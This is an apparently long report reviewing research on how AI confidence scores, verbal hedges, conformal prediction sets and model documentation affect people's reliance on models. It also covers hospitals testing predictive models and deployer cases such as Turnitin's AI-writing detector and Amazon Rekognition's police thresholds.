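Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, the workers made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use a model's. Half of the workers also saw how often the model was right on similar people, for example "8 times out of 10". These confidence scores were well calibrated, and the researchers chose cases evenly across confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

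Workers who saw no confidence scores used the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores used it significantly more often when confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate than the first group's.

The workers and the model found the same cases hard. When the model was confident, most workers already agreed with it, so the score had few decisions to change. When it was not, the workers' own predictions were no better. Some workers also knew each person's marital status, which their version of the model did not use, but this made no significant difference. (With only nine workers in each version of the experiment, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.)

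The insurer in the earlier examples gained from confidence scores because its checks caught errors. Guessing again from the same information is a much weaker check. Before paying for confidence scores, a deployer should therefore decide how it will handle doubtful outputs. It might send them to a specialist, or have someone look up the original document or phone the customer.

### Radiologists with AI probabilities

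In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimated probability that each condition was present. They compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average came no closer to the specialists' opinion. The AI improved their estimates when it was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. By contrast, seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

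Extra information should never make people's decisions worse on average if they use it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes the radiologists made. They gave the AI too little weight, which could not have done harm on its own because a small adjustment in the right direction is still an improvement. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its assessment was based on the same X-ray, and this mistake caused the harm.

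Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, while the AI puts it at 50%. If their evidence were independent, the correct combined probability would be 79%, because each would have a separate reason to go above 10%. But if the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow and already accounted for everything the radiologist saw, the correct probability would be 50%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent in that case counts the shadow twice and may order an unnecessary follow-up.

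The radiologists had received instructions, seen 50 examples of the AI's output and passed a comprehension test, so ordinary training may not prevent this mistake. Software could instead combine the radiologist's probability with the AI's. A formula that did this had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. A deployer could fit such a formula to its own records, though employees might change the probabilities they report once they know a formula will adjust them.

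### Do people notice bad scores?

Both of those experiments used models that performed well. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of confidence scores that are too high or too low. Its 126 participants tried to identify the city in a photograph with help from an AI. The AI was 70% accurate for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

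| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice | People who noticed the scores were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (right on average) | 57% | 11.9 points | |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

When the scores were ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% or more of the benefit, and most of them thought the scores were appropriate. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, an experiment with 130 people, similarly found that they did better with a calibrated model than with one whose confidence was high even when it was wrong.

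Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 people, but told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and showed them after each practice photograph whether it had been right. About three-quarters now recognised that the confidence scores were wrong. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly.

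A warning such as "this model tends to be overconfident" may therefore make end users rely on the model less without helping them correct its scores. It is better to correct the scores before anyone sees them.

### Hedges and explanations

Language models usually express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of these hedges on 404 people answering medical questions, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

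Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

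People relied on "quite sure" far more than on "pretty sure", though a developer might think of the two as synonyms. They also relied on "pretty sure" less than on "I would answer", which contains no statement of confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so differences of a few points mean little.

Readers also learn very little about a model's confidence from its ordinary explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the explanations scored about 0.6, not much better than guessing. Longer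 explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones in these cases, but the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate. The questions were hard and the readers were not experts, so, as with the income predictions, a warning was of little use to people who had no better answer. When readers departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

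Hedges must also appear on the outputs that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, recorded people telling an AI which puzzle pieces to place, and asked 210 other people to judge the AI's moves from its messages. With the AI's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves but still 74% of the right ones.

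However, the researchers had placed those hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. When they placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones, hedging could do more harm than good. A developer should therefore test whether a model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones before training it to hedge more.

For long answers, developers must also decide where to show uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing it for each token, for each relation stated in the answer and for the answer as a whole. The format did not change people's average confidence in the model's answers. But people who saw uncertainty for each token agreed with the model more and were more confident in their own final answers than people who saw it for each relation. More detailed uncertainty information may make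 an answer look more thoroughly checked than it is.

### How good is current models' confidence?

How reliable a confidence score is depends heavily on the task and on how the developer or deployer obtains the score. In the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that the probabilities of the tokens naming a move implied 97% confidence on average, but only 53% of the moves were right. When they asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the average gap between stated and observed accuracy fell from 44 percentage points to 15, and the AUC was 0.65.

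Researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All three appropriately became less certain when instructions were vague. But when the set contained several similar pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the models' stated uncertainty hardly changed. The models also seldom acted on their uncertainty. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

A model's probabilities for other events can be just as unreliable. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict whether learners would complete steps in a problem correctly. Its probabilities were 33 points too high on average, and 47 points too high when it had more context. They were also almost unrelated to what the learners did. Because they were fairly consistent from one run to the next, a deployer that tested the model only by repeating the same question would have wrongly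 concluded that they were reliable.

These tests don't cover GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may be better calibrated. But in the Princeton tests mentioned earlier, most agents also could not predict which tasks they would complete correctly. A deployer should treat a stated confidence of "90%" as untested until it has compared a few hundred such scores with outcomes on its own task.

Scores from different models are even harder to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems built by different people. On some questions, the players gave their own answer and then saw two AI answers, each with an explanation and a confidence score. On one question, one system answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and the other gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87%. When the players and the AIs disagreed,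 choosing an answer by its confidence score worked little better than chance.

The players seem to have realised this. Confidence barely predicted when they switched answers, and they mentioned it as a reason in only 2.2% of their decisions. They relied mostly on whether the two AIs agreed and on their own knowledge. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for an AI chosen at random. Gor and colleagues did not vary the scores experimentally, so better scores might have had more influence. A deployer that uses models from several developers should recalibrate each one on the same cases before comparing their confidence.

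### Sets of possible answers

A model can give a set of answers that probably includes the right one, instead of one answer with a probability. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose an insurer's model sorts claims by cause and gives a probability for each possible cause. The insurer builds its sets as follows.

1. It takes 99 past claims, similar to those it expects, whose true causes it knows.
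2. For each claim, it notes the probability that the model gave to the true cause.
3. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as its cut-off. Suppose this is 15%.
4. For each new claim, it lists every cause to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives a new claim 70% for a burst pipe, 20% for a storm and 10% for anything else, the set is "burst pipe or storm". If it gives 97% for a burst pipe, the set contains only "burst pipe". The clerk can see from a larger set that the model is less certain.

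The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of sets will contain the true cause. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new claims come from the same source as the 99 old ones. The average is also taken over possible samples of old claims, so a particular insurer with only 99 of them could easily get coverage anywhere from 83% to 95%.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all claims, so the set for a particular claim may be more or less likely than that to contain the true cause. Suppose 80% of claims are typed and their sets contain the true cause 97.5% of the time, while the sets for handwritten claims do so only 60% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but a clerk who expects 90% for a handwritten claim will trust the set far too much. The insurer can fix this by choosing a separate cut-off for handwritten claims if it has enough of them,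 but it can't do the same for kinds of claim that nobody has thought to separate.

The 90% describes all the cases taken together, while the size of the set tells the user about the particular case. Someone also has to choose the 90%, and as with a warning flag, customers need different levels because the consequences of errors differ between them. The method works better for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers than for writing a summary or a letter.

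Trials with people have had mixed results. In 2024 Cresswell and colleagues found that people labelled images and text more accurately with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size and the same coverage. Since the coverage was the same, the benefit must have come from the varying size. That same year, Dongping Zhang and colleagues compared showing people conformal sets with showing them the model's single best answer or its top few answers. The conformal sets were no better, and sometimes worse, for easy images, but they helped with images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were small.

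People can also do worse by choosing an answer outside the set a model gives them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested 2,751 people and found that those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could pick any answer. A hospital could hardly forbid doctors to make a diagnosis outside the set, but a company might accept such a rule for sorting routine claims.

### Fitting the score to the user

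Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in 2023 that calibrated confidence can mislead even a careful user when the user also has information about the case. Suppose a bank's perfectly calibrated model gives 100 applications a 40% chance of fraud and another 100 a 60% chance. A clerk is suspicious of half the applications in each group.

| Fraudulent applications | Model says 40% | Model says 60% |
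| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk suspicious | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Clerk not suspicious | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Among cases that the clerk finds suspicious, fraud is more likely when the model's score is lower. This could happen if unusual paperwork, which is often innocent, both raises the score and makes the clerk suspicious. A clerk who is suspicious despite a low score may have noticed something that isn't in the model's input, such as a nervous phone call.

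If the bank can investigate 100 applications, it will find 60 frauds by choosing applications the model scores at 60%. It could find 70 by choosing from the two groups in which the true fraud rate is 70%. But hardly anyone would think to do this, because the clerk would have to act on a suspicion when the model's score is low and drop it when the score is high.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores "aligned" with the user when this reversal does not occur. With aligned scores, there is always a best policy in which the user trusts a higher score at least as much as a lower one. Developers can align scores by calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, suspicious clerks would see 70% instead of the model's original 40%, and 50% instead of its original 60%.

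The two researchers tested the idea in 2025 with 703 people who played an online card game with help from an AI. Players tended to make better decisions when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and adjusting the scores in this way improved both the alignment and the decisions. The game was much simpler than checking loans, but the result may help explain why calibrated scores have disappointed in other experiments.

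A developer can't make this adjustment in advance, because it doesn't know what a deployer's staff will think of each case. It can supply the original scores, and the deployer can ask staff to record a first opinion before seeing them. Recording these opinions takes time, so it makes most sense for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Scores that only software sees

All these experiments showed the model's confidence to the person making the decision. A deployer can instead have its software use the confidence scores to decide which outputs go to a person, as the insurer did. This can work even with badly calibrated scores, if they still separate right outputs from wrong ones.

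The insurer's model had an AUC of 0.84, and checking the doubtful outputs saved $8,600 a month. Suppose its AUC were only 0.65, as in the puzzle task, and the software sent half of the wrong outputs and a fifth of the right ones to a checker. The insurer would check 2,150 forms a month, slightly more than before, and save $3,200. If the AUC were 0.55 and the software sent 30% of the wrong outputs and a fifth of the right ones, the insurer would save only $400 a month, which might not cover the setup cost.

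Evidence from real decisions is limited but encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues used their radiologists' results to calculate who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the prediction. For most patients the best choice was either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, because radiologists who saw the predictions used them badly. If they had combined the information correctly, a radiologist with AI would have been the best choice for many more patients.

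In 2023 Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions published a system that uses a diagnostic AI's confidence score to decide whether to accept the AI's result or defer to clinicians, based on what it has learned from past cases. On past mammograms from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. This study and the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues both estimated what routing would have achieved, so neither shows how staff would behave once software chose their cases.

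Reviewers would probably start to see a disproportionate share of the model's errors. The insurer's checkers would find errors in 21% of the forms they receive, although the model gets only 5% of all forms wrong, so they might distrust it in other work. The deployer could prevent this by telling them how it selects their cases and what the overall error rate is.

Reviewers might also do better if they form an opinion before they see the model's answer, since the radiologists often did better without the AI. This would be slow for a clerk who only compares a form with the model's reading of it, so a deployer should try both ways on a sample.

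### Confidence against overall accuracy

Only a few experiments have given people both a model's overall accuracy and its confidence in each case. In the largest, Rechkemmer and Yin had 1,224 online workers predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. They varied the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its accuracy on the first 20 dates (55% or 95%) and its confidence. The confidence scores were all between 50% and 80% for half of the workers, and all between 80% and 100% for the others. Workers learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates only after finishing them.

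The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, on the last 20 dates. All workers saw the same predictions for these dates, so only the information about the model differed.

| | Belief that the prediction was right | Switching to the model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High rather than low confidence | 0.56 | No detectable effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
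| Observed accuracy of 95% rather than 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Confidence had the largest effect on people's stated beliefs but no detectable effect on their behaviour. There was only weak evidence that higher confidence made people follow the model more, even before they knew how it had performed. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. People may also have repeated the confidence score when asked for their own belief, because both were numbers between 0 and 1.

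The experiment did not test the main purpose of per-case confidence, so it is weaker evidence for aggregate figures than it looks. Each worker saw either only high scores or only low ones, so the comparison shows whether people rely more on a model that is generally confident, not whether they rely on it more in the cases where it is most confident. Zhang and colleagues showed each worker a mix of high and low scores, and people did follow the model more when its confidence was high. The scores may also have been more influential because these workers were not told the model's accuracy on an earlier test.

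In the quiz tournament, teams could also stop an AI teammate from answering questions of a different type. They decided before each question, without seeing the AI's answer, and its recent accuracy was the best predictor of their decision. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by stopping AIs from answering, and that those eight achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. When teams instead chose between answers using the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time. An AI's record was thus a better guide than its confidence score, but the scores were uncalibrated and came from systems built by different people. In the salting game, where the stated chances were calibrated, students who saw the chance of freezing for each night did better than those who saw only a temperature.

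The experiments suggest that showing people a model's overall accuracy mainly affects how much they rely on it, while showing its confidence in each case can affect which outputs they rely on. If staff reject nearly everything a good model produces, the deployer should probably start by showing them how accurate it has been. Staff who accept nearly everything need information about individual cases, and the deployer has to make sure that information is accurate.

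Much of this adjustment can happen without confidence scores. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted almost all. Patients' death rates did not change. The hospital system could test whether confidence scores make rejections more selective by showing the scores to some of its radiologists and comparing which flags each group rejects.

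## Studies of people who choose and install models

Nearly all participants in the experiments with AI advice used a model that someone else had chosen. In a hospital or an insurance company, an engineer, a manager or a committee chooses the model, and these people are the most likely to read what a developer publishes. Researchers have studied them far less than end users. Most of the most relevant studies recorded opinions or asked organisations to describe their own practices. Two recorded what people chose, but neither compared ways of stating an error rate.

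### Choosing between two models

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) came closest to studying a real purchase. They recruited 38 engineers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals online, all of whom used AI at least once a week. Each participant chose between two models for describing a media company's photographs and between two others for subtitling broadcasts.

Participants first chose between models based on short descriptions. They then read an account of a real failure of similar software and a report on each model's risks, and could change their choice. For one pair of models, the reports were the risk sections of the models' model cards, the documents that developers publish about them. For the other pair, the reports used a new format that linked each risk to particular uses, listed the most important risks first and suggested ways to reduce them.

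Most people switched models whichever format they read. Among engineers, 82% switched after reading the new reports and 76% after the ordinary ones, compared with 70% and 62% of designers. These gaps amount to about two engineers and three designers, and media professionals did not switch more often with the new format. The researchers had picked models with similar strengths and risks, so there was no right choice, and the study can't show whether the new reports led to better choices. It also can't show how much of the switching the reports caused, because everyone had just read about a failure.

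Three of the researchers scored the reasons participants gave for their final choice, counting the risks mentioned and the remedies proposed, and rating how well each participant weighed the trade-offs. Engineers liked the new format least (58% preferred it to the ordinary card), but it significantly improved their reasons on all three measures. Media professionals liked it most (70%), but their reasons did not improve significantly on any measure. The groups were small, so this pattern could be chance. Even so, a developer that tests a new document only by asking customers whether they like it could easily pick one that helps them less in weighing risks and trade-offs.

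In a preliminary study for the same paper, 50 engineers wrote an email asking their manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. They rated the new report higher for its ways of reducing risks (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1), but not significantly higher for being easy to understand.

The new reports focused on risks rather than error rates. Software compiled them from the cards of similar models and records of past AI failures, without testing the models the reports described. Readers may therefore have become more careful without learning any test results for the model they were reading about. A developer could use the same layout to report error rates from its own tests of each use.

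### What analysts say they want

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no formal training in them. The analysts worked in fields such as finance, insurance and retail. Each explored an ordinary model card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, then saw a demonstration of an interactive card and tried it themselves. The interactive card let them compare the model's performance on different groups of sentences, type in their own sentences and add their own data.

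Eighteen of the 20 found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four thought it contained too much. These are only opinions, and people tend to be generous about a product when its designers show it to them. Nobody had to accept or reject a model. The analysts' wish to try their own examples is sensible, because a card that allowed this would let a deployer measure its own error rate.

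Crisan and colleagues had first interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language models and AI ethics. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand a model card or know how to act on it. Three said that terms such as "accuracy" and "precision" were hard even for students of the subject. One expert thought the model did well on a group of sentences, until they noticed how few sentences were in the group. The interactive card later included a warning for small groups. Another expert pointed out that some people read documentation only when they run into a problem. A deployer that does this will see the error rate only after choosing its model.

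Analysts can also only get what the people who write the cards can supply. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms, where anyone can download and modify a model. The interviewees were often unsure what to measure, and found that the available tests often failed to capture what their models could do. They were also unsure whether the original developer, the person who modified the model or the deployer should document its risks.

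Modifying a model can change its error rate. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some modified models were 21 times as likely as the originals to produce toxic text. A deployer may use a modified model whose maker relied on the original developer's figures, which no longer apply. Every published rate should therefore name the exact version tested.

### Do better cards lead to more downloads?

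Hugging Face runs the largest of these open platforms. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 32,111 model cards that were on it in October 2022. Only 43% of models had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on how the developer trained the model, 17.4% on its limitations and 15.4% on its evaluation. About a quarter of the evaluation sections discussed results, although the automated analysis worked sentence by sentence and may have missed numbers in tables.

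People download many models without the detail that analysts may ask for. Even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, only 47% of the cards had an evaluation section. Some users may have found the results elsewhere, since 67% of the 100 cards included a citation, often to a research paper.

Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each, which took 40 minutes on average. The researchers uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads, and made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

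Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about as much as those of the comparison models (2.4%). Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have affected the comparison models too. The experiment is therefore mixed evidence that detailed cards increase downloads, and it can't show which part of a card matters.

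Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people relied on the models appropriately. Someone may download a model only to test it and reject it, and one company's automated system can download the same model thousands of times. The count also includes both good and bad choices. Suppose 1,000 companies consider a model that reads typed forms well and handwritten ones badly, and 400 of them have mostly typed forms. The numbers in this table are invented.

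| | Downloads by the 400 with typed forms | Downloads by the 600 with handwritten forms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No card | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Card with only praise for the model | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Card with an error rate for each kind of form | 360 | 20 | 380 |

Only the card with error rates leads most of the companies the model suits to choose it and most of the others to avoid it. But that card gets fewer downloads than having no card at all, and the card with only praise gets the most. A platform could run a better experiment by adding error rates to a random half of its cards and later asking a sample of downloaders what they used the model for and how they checked it.

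Bajcsy and Keyrouz looked for the same link in observational data in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026). They ranked models once by downloads and once by how many words their model cards shared with a draft documentation standard. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.33 in a sample of about 100 models, 0.31 in a sample of 16 and −0.04 among 39 of the most popular models. The result for the 16 models could easily be due to chance.

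Even the correlation of 0.33 is weak evidence about error rates, because a long card will tend to share more words with any template, whether or not it gives an error rate. Developers may also write longer cards for models that are already popular.

### Hospitals that test models on their own data

The best survey evidence on how many deployers also check models themselves comes from American hospitals. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to predict how inpatients' health would change, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals using predictive models tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44% tested for bias.

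Each hospital reported what share of its models it had tested for accuracy. The 61% probably counts only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, so the other 39% may include hospitals that had tested some. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey for the US health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* and separated the two groups.

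| Share of models tested | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All or most | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Some or a few | 17% | 11% | 29% | 17% |

Another 15% of hospitals in 2024 did not know whether they had tested their models for accuracy, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The hospital's chief information officer typically answers the survey. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested a model, the hospital is probably not using test results to decide when staff should override the model.

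A hospital that reports testing a model may have learned little from it. Penda's small early audit would count as a local test, but it missed the kind of harmful advice that a larger review later found. The survey also relied on hospitals' own accounts of their behaviour, and about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 did not respond.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test their predictive models. Testing was less common at rural hospitals and, as *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes, at those serving deprived areas. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models also tested more often than those using models from their record-system supplier. The hospitals that depend most on a developer's figures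 therefore seem least likely to check them.

Small hospitals that tried to test a model would struggle to do it well because they have too few patients. Suppose a model predicts a complication that affects 2% of inpatients. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year will see 20 patients with the complication. If the model flags 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%. In a health system with 50,000 admissions, 1,000 patients will have the complication, and the interval around the same 80% would run from 77% to 82%.

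Small hospitals could estimate a model's error rate more precisely by pooling their records. The companies that supply record systems are well placed to organise this, because 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from them. They could then publish separate results for small and rural hospitals.

### Who reads the figures?

Chang and colleagues also report who is accountable for evaluating predictive AI. In 2024, 66% of hospitals that used it named a special committee or task force, 60% named heads of departments and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one group. A developer that sells to hospitals should therefore write for doctors and managers as well as engineers. Six of the ten experts Crisan and colleagues interviewed thought the standard model card suited engineers better than other readers.

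Chang and colleagues do not report which figures these committees ask vendors for, which they receive or whether they trust them. Interviews can help answer this, but people may say they want error rates because it sounds responsible. Researchers could compare committee members' answers with the questions their hospital sent to vendors, the documents the vendors returned and the final decision. If a committee asked for an error rate, received none and bought the product anyway, the figure probably mattered less than its members would say in an interview.

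In October 2026 the US government finalised its plan to stop requiring health record systems to show the "source attributes" of predictive tools, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Those attributes had given hospitals some of these figures. The government had justified the plan partly on the grounds that they had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

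Hospitals answered the 2023 and 2024 surveys before the attributes became available, so the surveys can't show whether the attributes were useful. The evidence on drug labels suggests that many doctors would never have looked at the attributes. A committee choosing a tool for a whole hospital has more time and more reason to read them.

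## Cases in which deployers were given error figures

Surveys record whether hospitals say they tested a model, but not what they did with the developer's figures. Journalists, researchers and regulators have documented a few cases in more detail, involving a detector of AI writing, face recognition, a hospital sepsis alarm and a medical transcription tool.

Most of these cases became well known because something went wrong. A university that reads an error rate, sets a sensible rule and has no trouble rarely makes the news, so the cases can't show how often deployers ignore what developers tell them. They also can't show whether another format would have worked better, because no comparable group of deployers received the same information in a different form. But unlike most experiments, they involve real organisations making decisions that affected students, suspects and patients.

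### Turnitin's 1%

Turnitin sells software that universities use to check students' work for copying. In April 2023 it added a detector that estimates how much of a paper an AI wrote. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* gives a rate of less than 1% for false positives, which are fully human-written texts that the detector identifies as AI-generated. The company also told teachers to be very skeptical of the predictions, according to the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*.

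Vanderbilt University submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. Its *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) calculates that at Turnitin's stated 1% false positive rate, the detector could have wrongly labelled about 750 of them as AI-written. The calculation treats every paper as human-written, so 750 is close to the maximum if Turnitin's rate was right. Vanderbilt switched the detector off in August 2023. Baylor University let its access lapse at the end of that year, and its *Turnitin AI Expiration* also gives doubts about accuracy as a main reason.

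Turning the percentage into a yearly count probably helped Vanderbilt's staff picture the consequences, but the count was only one reason for their decision. They also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector worked, and they cited research suggesting that such detectors more often flag people writing in a second language. In that research, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers, but the research did not test Turnitin's detector. Vanderbilt also doubted that anyone could detect AI writing reliably, so it might have made the same decision even if Turnitin had stated a rate of 0.1%.

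A teacher with a flagged paper needs to know what share of flags are false, which is different from the share of human-written papers that are flagged. Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin's chief product officer published enough information to estimate it. By then, Turnitin (2023) had scored 38.5 million submissions and rated 9.6% of them as more than 20% AI-written. If fewer than 1% of human-written papers score that high, false flags make up less than 1% of all submissions, or at most about one flag in ten. The share would be higher in a course where few students use AI. If they used it for only 20 of 1,000 papers, up to about a third of the flags would be false, even if the detector caught all 20.

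The same update narrowed the original claim of a rate below 1% to scores above 20%. Turnitin had found more false positives at lower scores, but did not say how many. It considered hiding those scores, but teachers objected that this would take away information they could use, so it put an asterisk beside the scores instead. In 2024 it stopped showing a number for scores from 1% to 19%.

Turnitin also published an error rate of about 4% for single sentences, but defined it in two incompatible ways. It first defined the rate as the likelihood that the detector highlights a sentence when a person wrote it. It then said that 4 of every 100 highlighted sentences may be human-written. Suppose people wrote 9,000 of 10,000 sentences and the detector highlights 900 of the 1,000 written by AI. Under the first definition, it would also highlight 360 human sentences, so 29% of its highlights would be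 wrong, compared with 4% under the second. Many teachers would probably confuse the two figures, since the company that built the detector did.

Turnitin has continued to change the detector. The University of Bristol told staff in its *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) that Turnitin had updated the model on October 14, so a student's score might differ between a draft and the final submission. Turnitin did not rescore older papers. A teacher could easily take a rise in score between drafts as evidence of cheating unless the report gives the model version.

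Even a well-stated error rate is of limited use to teachers, because they cannot reliably check a flag. The insurer in the earlier examples can look at the original form. A teacher can talk to the student or compare the paper with the student's earlier work, as Turnitin and Vanderbilt both suggest, but an honest student may still be unable to prove they wrote it. When checks are this weak and a false accusation does serious harm, switching the detector off can be the right decision even if its error rate is low.

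### Amazon's advice to the police

Face recognition software compares a photograph with a database and gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The user can set a threshold, and the software returns only faces that score above it. Although companies often write these scores as percentages, a score of 99% does not mean that the two photographs have a 99% chance of showing the same person.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of the US Congress with 25,000 police photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use 99%, and that its own test at that setting had produced no false matches against more than 850,000 faces.

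The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's first police customers, told Gizmodo in January 2019 that it did not set or use a threshold. Its system returned five possible matches for each search, however low their scores. One advantage is that an officer who always sees five faces knows that most of them must be wrong, while a single face above a threshold of 99% may look like proof. The disadvantage is that when the person is not in the database, the officer still gets five suspects, with nothing to indicate that all of them are wrong.

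Amazon's advice was unlikely to change this, because customers could ignore it by leaving the default setting in place. Amazon could have made 99% the default threshold for police accounts, so that a force wanting a lower one would have had to choose it. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year in June 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021.

### A stricter setting that lasted a month

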